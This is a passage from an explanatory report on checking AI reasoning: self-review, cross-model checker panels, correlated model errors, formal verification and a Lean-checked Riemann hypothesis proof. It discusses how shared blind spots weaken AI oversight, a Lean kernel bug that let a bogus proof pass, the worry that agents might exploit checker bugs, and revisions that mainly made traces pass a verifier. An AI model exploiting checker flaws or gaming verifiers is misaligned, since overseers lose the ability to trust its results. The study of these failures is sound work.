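For each competition problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the flaws it found to write better versions. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the best proofs. The model completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its proofs.

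These results are strong evidence that a trained model can check its own proofs usefully, though they cover only 24 problems and required a great deal of computing. They do not include a false acceptance rate for the checks. Suppose each check independently had a 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw. The flawed proof would then pass all 64 checks only about 0.1% of the time. The false alarm rate would also have to be very low, because even a 1% chance per check would stop a sound proof almost half the time. But if the model had learned an incorrect theorem and relied on it in every check, the same mistake would pass all 64.

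## What does a different model or a panel of checkers add?

A second checker helps to the extent that it is competent and makes different errors from the first. Suppose three checkers each miss 30% of the errors in a set of solutions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error only 2.7% of the time on average (0.3³). If they always miss the same errors, the panel still misses 30%, so the second and third checkers add nothing.

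Real checkers usually fall in between. Suppose one error in five comes from a misconception that all three checkers share, and each checker independently misses 12.5% of the other errors. Each still misses 30% overall, but all three miss only about 20.2%. Adding more checkers with the same misconception can't bring that share below 20%.

Checkers need to be accurate as well as independent. A checker that tosses a coin makes errors unrelated to anyone else's, but its verdicts carry no information. Adding checkers can also increase false alarms. If three independent checkers each wrongly flag 10% of sound solutions and miss 30% of errors, a panel that rejects on a single flag will reject 27.1% of sound solutions and miss 2.7% of errors. Requiring two flags lowers false rejections to 2.8% but raises missed errors to 21.6%.

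### Checkers from other model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and factual questions. Their main comparison used 21 models from four families (a developer's series of related models in different sizes). Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families. The researchers compared the checker gain, which is precision minus the solver's accuracy, across these three cases.

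Gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. They were also more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

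The researchers measured how alike two models were by comparing numerical summaries of the models' solutions. Across 108 solver-checker pairs from different families, checkers more similar to the solver accepted more wrong answers, and the gain was smaller.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a self-check because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such a phrase does not prove that the model really checked its work, but the explanation fits the other results. If a solver has already removed the errors it can recognise, it will probably accept the remaining ones again.

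Part of the difference may arise because weaker solvers have more room to improve. A model that is right 90% of the time can add at most 10 points by checking its own answers, but up to 50 by checking those of a model that is right half the time. The averages across families include many weaker solvers, so strong checkers could add more there. The similarity result has a related problem, because two models that usually reach the right answer will probably also write similar solutions. This objection applies less to the false acceptance rates, though a strong model's errors are probably also harder to spot.

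The benefit also depended on the task, with larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles, where a checker can test a proposed answer without first solving the problem. To confirm a fact, a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver, so a second model helps only if it has knowledge the first lacks.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Models from different developers often share training data and methods, and their errors overlap far more than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they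 chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company, or built on the same design, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A developer who chooses a second model only because it comes from a different company may therefore get nearly the same answers from both.

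These figures need careful interpretation. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so models with nothing in common could still agree more than a third of the time when both are wrong. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both erred, not how often both erred.

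Shared mistakes do affect checking. Kim and colleagues graded other models using one model's answers as the key. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had gotten wrong itself.

Judges that read free-text answers also favour models like themselves. To show this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reflect accuracy, since two good models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, has the form

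similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of a set of four-option questions would give the same answer 81.3% of the time if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3). If they instead give the same answer 90% of the time, their similarity is 0.46, where 0 means they are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

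Nine judges then decided, without an answer key, whether answers from a range of models were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged, all nine judges still tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, where 0 would mean no relation.

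Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models are better at checking models from other families can still be true, because a strong checker may catch many of a weak solver's errors even if it shares the mistakes of other strong models. Lu's experiments provide little evidence about the harder case of one leading model checking another, because they used open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

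### A new session or a different model?

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to give the same model only the finished work in a new conversation. The model has the same weights and knowledge, but it no longer sees the discussion that led to the work or treats the text as its own reply. That might remove the blind spot Tsui found.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review its own work, either in the original conversation or in a new one. The work consisted of ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The score was F1, which combines the share of reported errors that matched a planted one with the share of planted errors found.

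The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new session, based on the first of three runs, in which it scored 37.2 and the original conversation 25.7. In a later version, Song corrected the claim that this ranking held in every run. Song also excluded one run of reviews from the original conversation because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so there was no way to confirm that a model had produced them. Averaged over the remaining runs, the new session scored 28.6 and the original conversation 27.1, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). After the correction, a second review in the original conversation still scored lower than a single review in a new session (21.7 to 28.6).

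The follow-up study *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the same work and earlier reviews, and added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 900 sessions in all. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3, not significantly more than the 28.6 scored by the original model in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, scored 24.0, or 27.0 when it did not see the original request, both below the original model's 28.6.

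Pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 made more difference than replacing one with the other. In the first run, one new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two new-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

The paired reviewers were still not independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, while independent reviewers with the same rates would have found about 96. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

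It is also unclear whether the mixed pair did better because GPT-5.4 was different or because it was better at finding errors. On the 29 pieces of work where all the necessary sessions succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The gap is too small to rule out chance, so a developer with a stronger reviewer might do almost as well by using it twice. Separating the two explanations would require several models to each write the work and review one another's.

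The 14-point gain is also provisional for other reasons. Song is the sole author of both papers, and the records for Claude's reviews do not include its raw output. Song also left out 14 failed calls to the other models. The 14-point gain comes from the first run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. A program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by comparing their wording with Korean descriptions. Because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, the program may have missed some of the errors Claude found. When Song made a similar comparison with published data from older models, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors, which could also be chance.

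The best choice of reviewer may depend on the kind of work. On code, Claude's new-session reviews scored 40.7 and GPT-5.4's scored 37.2, but on tutorials GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 and Claude scored 24.5. Other models also introduced their own errors. By a rough keyword count, 9% of their false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often when it claimed that a tool or feature mentioned in the work did not exist.

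### Combining the verdicts

A panel can vote on answers or on verdicts. In a vote on answers, each model solves the problem and the most common answer wins. This works badly when models tend to give the same wrong answer. If one model out of three were right and the other two chose at random among three wrong options, those two would agree and outvote the right one a third of the time. At the average rate of agreement that Kim and colleagues found between wrong models on four-option questions, they would do so about 60% of the time.

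In a vote on verdicts, each checker accepts or rejects a given solution. The checkers can all check the same thing, or each can check a different aspect, such as the arithmetic, the units or whether the answer addresses the question. Splitting the work by aspect makes the checkers less likely to overlook the same error, even if they are copies of one model. But a simple majority is then a poor rule, because if only one checker examines the arithmetic, approvals from two others are not evidence against its objection. Counting approvals still gives a rough ranking of several solutions, but one serious objection may be enough to reject a solution.

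Weighting the verdicts gives more influence to better checkers. If the checkers' errors are independent, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by t/f, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), where t is the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts and f is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts.

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, so the odds start at 1.5. One checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Two lenient checkers accept 90% and 80%. If the better checker rejects a solution and the lenient ones accept it, the odds become

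1.5 × (0.1/0.7) × (0.9/0.8)² = 0.27

This corresponds to a 21% chance that the solution is correct, yet a majority vote would accept it. The calculation requires the acceptance rates, which a developer can measure on solutions with known answers. Without such solutions, the developer can estimate the rates from how often the checkers agree, assuming that good checkers tend to agree with one another. But checkers that make the same mistakes also agree, so this method will make them look reliable.

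Discussion lets checkers respond to each other's reasons. A checker that finds a real error can explain it to those that missed it, which voting alone does not allow. However, a confident but mistaken checker could persuade the rest.

### How Reasoning Jury works

Reasoning Jury, which Wang and colleagues built at Amazon, combines separate checks with discussion. In the first phase, each juror reads the problem, the numbered steps of the trace and the final solution, then lists any defects. For each defect, the juror gives the steps concerned, an explanation, a quotation from the trace and a severity rating of neutral, minor, major or fatal. The jurors do not see each other's lists, so one juror's early opinion cannot sway the others.

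The second phase has two versions. In *consolidation*, one model receives all the lists and repeats the whole check. Its instructions are to treat the listed defects as leads, confirm each against the trace, and add anything the jurors missed. The number of jurors who reported a defect does not count as evidence.

In *deliberation*, a moderator runs a debate by choosing which juror speaks next and asking that juror to defend, clarify or give up a particular point. The juror rereads the trace before replying. The debate ends when a full round brings no new argument, everyone agrees or the arguments start to repeat. A defect enters the final verdict if a majority of jurors endorsed it or nobody contested it.

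The moderator receives neither the problem nor the trace. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a moderator with its own opinion could suppress a dissenting juror by not calling on it, but they did not test whether withholding the trace helps.

They evaluated the system mainly on Hard2Verify, the set of competition proofs with expert labels on every step. The table gives Balanced F1 for six panels. It also includes two simple alternatives to discussion: flagging a step when most jurors flag it, and flagging it when any juror does.

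| Panel | Best single juror | Majority vote | Any juror's flag | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three others | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
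| Three copies of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 |

Panels without GPT-5.4 scored much higher than their best member. The paper's abstract says that a jury of open models outperforms frontier models and names Opus, Sonnet and Gemini. The claim doesn't hold for GPT-5.4, which the abstract leaves out. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, higher than every open jury, and adding four other jurors raised that by half a point, far less than the margin of error of about 2.5 points. With the benchmark's own simpler prompt, GPT-5.4 alone scored 85.3, higher than any jury in the table.

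The results were similar on DeltaBench, which has longer and more varied traces. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 in Balanced F1 after deliberation, compared with 58.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.8 for GPT-5.4. According to the annotators, only about one in six of the sections the jury flagged contained a fault, and the two single models did no better. A jury of this kind therefore does not avoid false alarms on such traces.

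The open jury is much cheaper than Opus. Checking the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify cost $79.13 with Opus, $12.35 (about 16% as much) with three copies of gpt-oss-120b and deliberation, and $6.50 (about 8%) with consolidation. The saving comes entirely from the model's lower price, $0.62 instead of $25 per million output tokens. Deliberation used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus and almost 11 times as many calls. It is also slow because the jurors have to respond in turn. Wang and colleagues do not give a cost for GPT-5.4, which the jury failed to beat.

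### How much of the gain comes from repeated sampling?

The three copies of gpt-oss-120b have the same weights and therefore the same knowledge, so their checks differ only because of random sampling. Together they still beat the best of their single checks by 13 points, a gain that cannot come from using different models.

Most of the gain came from running the same check three times and pooling the results, not from discussion. Flagging every step that any copy had flagged raised the score from 69.3 to 80.2, about five sixths of the total gain, and deliberation added another 2.1 points. Pooling alone also matched consolidation, which scored 80.3 but needs an extra model call. For two of the six panels, deliberation scored slightly lower than pooling.

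Pooling worked because each copy was cautious. About 85% of the steps each copy flagged were wrong, but each caught only 52% to 55% of the wrong steps. Together they caught 74%, and precision fell only to 81%. Independent checks with the same rates would have caught about 90%, so the copies shared many of their misses, but far from all.

A majority vote discards this advantage because a flag from only one copy is outvoted two to one. That is why majority voting scored below the best single check for every panel in the table. This also fits Pandit and colleagues' finding that a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by a smaller model barely changed its score.

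Some of the jury's gain may only make up for errors missed because of its prompt. Wang and colleagues told jurors to report a defect only if they could describe it very specifically, so jurors probably left out suspected errors that they could not describe precisely. With the benchmark's simpler prompt, which requires a verdict on every step, Pandit and colleagues measured 74.6 for a single check by gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting. Against that baseline, the jury's lead would be about 8 points instead of 13. This comparison is rough because the scores come from separate experiments.

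Mixing models may still be useful. The panel of five small and medium models scored 80.8, slightly less than the three copies of gpt-oss-120b, but the panel consisted of gpt-oss-120b and four weaker models. A fair test would compare three copies of one model with three different models of equal ability. The available results suggest that a developer should first run a good checker several times and pool its flags, then test whether a different model adds anything. A different model has the most to offer on errors that the first model makes every time, because repeated sampling cannot catch them.

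### Does the jury's explanation help the solver?

A panel also produces explanations, which the benchmark scores don't measure. Wang and colleagues tested the value of these explanations with Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia. The model wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, a school competition, and 80% of the 1,920 answers were right. A panel of four other open models flagged 877 of the solutions.

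This jury was a strict filter, flagging 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers but also 505 of the 1,536 with right ones. Of the 1,043 solutions it did not flag, 98.8% had the right answer, compared with 80% of all solutions, a checker gain of almost 19 points. Some of the flags on solutions with right answers may have identified real flaws that did not affect the result, but no human reviewed them.

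Nemotron then attempted each flagged problem again, given its earlier solution. Its new answers were right 71.2% of the time when the feedback only listed the suspect steps by number, and 76.2% when it also included the jury's diagnosis and severity rating for each defect. The fuller feedback led it to correct more wrong answers (181 against 146) and change fewer right answers to wrong ones (18 against 27). Across all 1,920 solutions, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 86.2% with the step numbers alone and to 88.5% with the full feedback.

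The 5-point difference is good evidence that the explanations contained useful information, though some of them stated the correct value, so the jury did part of the solving. The jury's share of the larger rise, from 57.6% before the retry to 76.2% after it, is unknown because Wang and colleagues did not test a retry without feedback. The jury had selected solutions that looked faulty, so a fresh attempt at the same problems would probably have been right more often even without feedback.

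## What can a formal check guarantee?

A formal check guarantees that the conclusion follows from the stated premises. It also avoids the risk that two language models miss the same error because they learned from similar data. It cannot establish that the premises are true, or that the formal text means the same as the ordinary sentences it was translated from.

### Proof assistants and constraint solvers

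In a *proof assistant*, people or models write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks them. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean does this in two stages. The *elaborator*, a large program that users can extend, expands the author's shorthand into a minimal logical language. The *kernel*, a much smaller program, then checks every step. Only the kernel has to be correct for the proof to be valid, because it checks whatever the elaborator produces.

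The kernel accepts the earlier proof by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n² only if it includes both the case n = 1 and the step from n to n + 1. In a proof by cases, the author must likewise show that the cases cover every possibility and prove each one. A model checker approved the Hard2Verify proof in which Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a case, but a kernel would have rejected it.

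Mathematicians adopted these programs partly because human reviewers cannot fully check some proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of review, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. According to Xataka, Hales announced a project in 2003 to check the proof by machine and finished it in 2014.

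A *constraint solver* looks for values that make a set of formulas true together. To test whether a conclusion follows, software gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. Suppose the premises are x > 3 and y = x + 1, and the conclusion is y > 4. The solver searches for a counterexample, a case where both premises hold but y is 4 or less. None exists, so the conclusion follows. Nobody has to write a proof, but the formulas must stay within the kinds of mathematics the solver can handle, and on hard problems it may run out of time without an answer.

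### A correct calculation about the wrong period

In the electricity trace, the solver compared all of 2024 with eleven months of 2025. A simple translation into formulas would set 2024 output to 412 GWh and 2025 output to 448 GWh, then check whether the rise rounds to 8.7%. Since 36/412 is 0.0874, a constraint solver would confirm that it does. The formulas don't include months, so no logical rule can detect that one is missing.

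The verdict changes if someone encodes the label:

| What the formulas say about 2025 | Claim tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output was 448 | The rise rounds to 8.7% | Proved |
| Output was 448 plus an unknown amount for the missing month, which is not negative | The rise rounds to 8.7% | Not proved; 41 GWh in the missing month would make the rise nearly 19% |
| The same | The rise was at least 8.7% | Proved |

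All three results are correct for the formulas given. Detecting the label and encoding it is the difficult part, and a model that does both might well have caught the error without a formal tool. The formal check becomes more useful if a developer writes a general rule once, for example that every figure must be labelled with its period and that a program may compare only figures with the same period. Software can then apply the rule to every comparison, if the model records the periods correctly.

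### How VeriCoT checks ordinary reasoning

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) extended formal checks to reasoning about documents. The VeriCoT system translates each step of a trace into *first-order logic*, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, including statements that use "for every" and "there exists". A constraint solver called Z3 then tests the formulas.

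Their example is a rule that a child qualifies for benefits if the child is under 21 and lives with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. VeriCoT processes the steps of the answer in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. It reuses names it has already defined, such as "charlie" and "birth year", and adds new ones only if it needs them. If it still can't express the step after up to three rounds, VeriCoT marks the step as *untranslatable*.
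2. Z3 tests whether the established statements contradict the formula. If they do, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. Otherwise, Z3 tests whether the established statements entail the formula. If they do, the step passes.
4. If they do neither, a model proposes extra premises from the question, the document or common sense. VeriCoT translates these too and discards any that conflict with the established statements. This precaution is necessary because contradictory premises entail every conclusion.
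5. If the formula now follows, the step passes. If not, it is *ungrounded*.

The answer about Charlie needs three extra premises:

| Step in the trace | Premise supplied | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| He is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
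| Charlie qualifies | None | |

The third step is narrower than the rule in the document but follows from it, because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21.

Feng and colleagues write that if the trace had said "at most 15" instead of "at most 18", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. By their own definitions, the right verdict would be "ungrounded", because the two statements are compatible and a 14-year-old satisfies both. To get a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit, such as a premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one. A formula can easily omit part of what the sentence it represents tells a reader. Here, a reader knows that someone born in 2005 was 17 or 18 at the end of 2023 or shortly before it, but the formula contains only the upper limit.

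### How often do traces pass?

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of small collections of facts and rules, SARA covers tax law, and BioASQ asks biomedical questions about research abstracts. The last two columns are estimates from the published figures:

| Test | Solver's accuracy | Traces that passed | Right answers among passes | Traces with right answers accepted | Traces with wrong answers accepted |
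|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 56% | about 11% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 17% | about 10% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 26% | about 21% |

The checker added 18 points on ProofWriter, where the text already consists of explicit facts and rules, but 7 on tax law and 3 on the biomedical questions in BioASQ. On BioASQ, traces with wrong answers passed the check almost as often as traces with right ones.

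A failed check was even less informative about the answer. About 61% of the failed traces on ProofWriter, and about 80% on the other two tests, still had the right answer. The checker was probably right to fail some of these traces, since a faulty step can still lead to a right answer. The figures measure only final answers, so they don't show how many of the passing traces had sound reasoning.

When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for missing premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 0.6% on SARA and 2.9% on BioASQ. Ordinary reasoning leaves so much unstated that almost nothing passes without extra premises. A model supplies these premises after it has been given the step they are meant to support, which makes convenient assumptions more likely. In the electricity trace, for example, it might add the premise that both figures cover a full year. If nobody has encoded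 the months, this premise is consistent with the other formulas, and the conclusion follows.

As a safeguard, VeriCoT can use a model to judge the premises. Depending on the test, the model judged that 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to the text were supported by it, and that 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises were acceptable. These rates still leave many traces in doubt. If a trace relied on five common-sense premises, each with an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, all five would be acceptable only 42% of the time. The model can also be wrong, so the final verdict depends on its judgement as well as on Z3.

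Supplying premises mainly increased the number of traces that passed. A simpler method, which translated the steps directly without supplying missing premises, passed 10.0% of the traces on ProofWriter and 4.8% on SARA. Of the traces it passed, 96.1% on ProofWriter and 94.1% on SARA were right, both higher than VeriCoT's rates.

Letting the model revise a rejected trace also raised the pass rate, to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 25.2% on SARA and 33.4% on BioASQ. But accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on each test, and it fell on ProofWriter. The feedback mostly helped the model write traces that VeriCoT could prove.

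### When the translation is wrong

In *autoformalisation*, a model translates ordinary language into a formal one. A step that can't be translated produces an error message, but a mistranslation fails silently because the formula is still syntactically valid. The formal tool then gives a correct verdict on the wrong statement. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the formulas follow from the premises, and that either may misrepresent the text.

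Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for rejection, ahead of more visible failures. Revision reduced ungrounded steps and contradictions, but the rate of translation failures barely changed. A solver can add a missing reason to its trace, but that doesn't help if the formal language can't express the step.

A vote among other models, as in TheoremForge, can catch careless errors in translating a statement into formal language, but models that share a misreading will approve the same wrong formula. The guarantee for the whole process is therefore no stronger than that vote.

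A translation can also look complete when its definitions are empty. In a 2025 forum post, *MENTA v6* claimed to formalise an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory, "without sorry". In Lean, "sorry" marks a missing proof. A reader then quoted a line whose comment called it a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A theorem about a placeholder may be valid in Lean, but it proves nothing about the real function.

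*VeryTrace* limits how much of a trace has to be fully formal. Its notation records which earlier steps each step uses, turns calculations into expressions a program can run, and fits other inferences into standard patterns of deduction. Fixed programs check the calculations, the links between steps and any stated constraints. A language model judges whatever the programs can't, and the system then repairs the trace using the errors found. VeryTrace improved accuracy on competition mathematics, robot planning and questions about family relationships over models that had neither this check nor worked examples.

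In the electricity trace, a program following this design could recompute 36/412 and confirm that the solver used the numbers from the tool result. A model would have to judge whether an eleven-month figure can be used for a full year. VeryTrace's guarantee therefore covers less of the trace than a full translation would, but separating the two kinds of check makes it clearer which verdicts come from fixed rules and which from a model.

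### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest recent case for formal checks comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, says where the zeta function equals zero, which is closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable version. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, his attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable. Mathematicians could not review the argument in the usual way, so confidence in the result depended on the formal check.

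A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* attributes the verdict to the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, but that organisation endorsed the statement and did not issue it.

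Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", all of which the statement answers. The questions are whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

The one-line formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge used a definition that others had already written in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis there the year before. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the definition, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof.

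*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the other checks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran them with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. All 175,187 of the library's files, called modules, compiled without errors. Fixed programs gave the verdicts, and dozens of other people reported that the library compiled for them too, so the checks did not rely on the agent's judgment alone.

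To check that the code proved the right statement, the communities wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check is essential because an author can declare any statement an axiom in Lean, including the one to be proved.

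To answer the last question, several programs checked an export of the proof. The export contains only data, so malicious code in the library could not interfere with the checkers. A checker called nanoda, written independently in another programming language, accepted the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

A third checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five modules but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related program neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. The newer version of con-leche accepted it.

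The sources also disagree about whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the full export. The communities' statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), citing a 22 November update of Sutherland's log, reports that the check was still running. Someone else may have finished the same check sooner. The difference matters little to the case for the proof, since the kernel had already accepted every module separately and other checkers had accepted the whole export.

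### Can the kernel itself be wrong?

A kernel bug could let a false proof pass. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof appear checked. Sutherland compiled the Riemann library with version 4.33.1, so acceptance by that version alone would have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

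In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner explains that Lean's developers had long recommended checking proofs with several programs, since different programs are unlikely to have the same bug. In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who created con-leche, says he has not seen an agent try this unless told to.

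He responded by proving the checker correct. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. People still have to trust that the computer runs the program correctly and that the theorem about con-leche is stated correctly. These assumptions are much easier to accept than 17 million lines of unread argument. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong with the Riemann proof at about zero.

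### What the proof leaves open

A formal proof can establish that a statement is true without helping anyone understand why. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the note that accompanied the proof, in which Alpöge says he had not mastered much of the mathematics around it. Several mathematicians criticised him for releasing the proof in this state. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that it does not answer the question "why?", which he considers the purpose of mathematics. This is a serious complaint about the proof's value to mathematics, but not evidence that the theorem is false.

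The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. By then, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explanation of the proof's methods.

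The formal statement is also needed to see the scope of the result. Alpöge's library also proves a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians sometimes use the same name for a much broader conjecture, so someone who saw only the name and a successful check could think the library proves more than it does.

### Where the specification is the hard part

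A long formal proof can be valid even if some of its intermediate steps were mistranslated from the human proof. Dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved, in 13 million lines of Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that they proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. If an agent misread a step and formalised something else, the proof would still hold as long as the chain of theorems led to the right final statement. People have to check only that statement and the definitions it uses.

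In VeriCoT, by contrast, a mistranslation at any point can invalidate the result. The user wants to know whether the trace itself is sound, so every formula has to match its sentence. A formal proof that reached the same conclusion through different steps would not show that the solver's reasoning was valid.

Software needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and an incomplete one can let a useless program pass a formal check. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A payment system has many more requirements, and the person who forgets one while writing the program may also forget it in the specification.

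The eigenvector program that Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected used a formula that a proof assistant could have certified in exact arithmetic, but the program failed because of rounding. Formal verification would have caught this error only if the specification described the computer's rounded arithmetic and the required accuracy.

Everyday claims rarely come with an agreed specification. In the claim "Output rose in 2025", "2025" could mean the calendar year or the months available so far, and "output" could mean the amount generated or the amount delivered to customers. A formal check can enforce any of these definitions once someone chooses it, but it can't determine which one the user meant.

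## What happens when answers are selected or models trained on a checker's verdicts?

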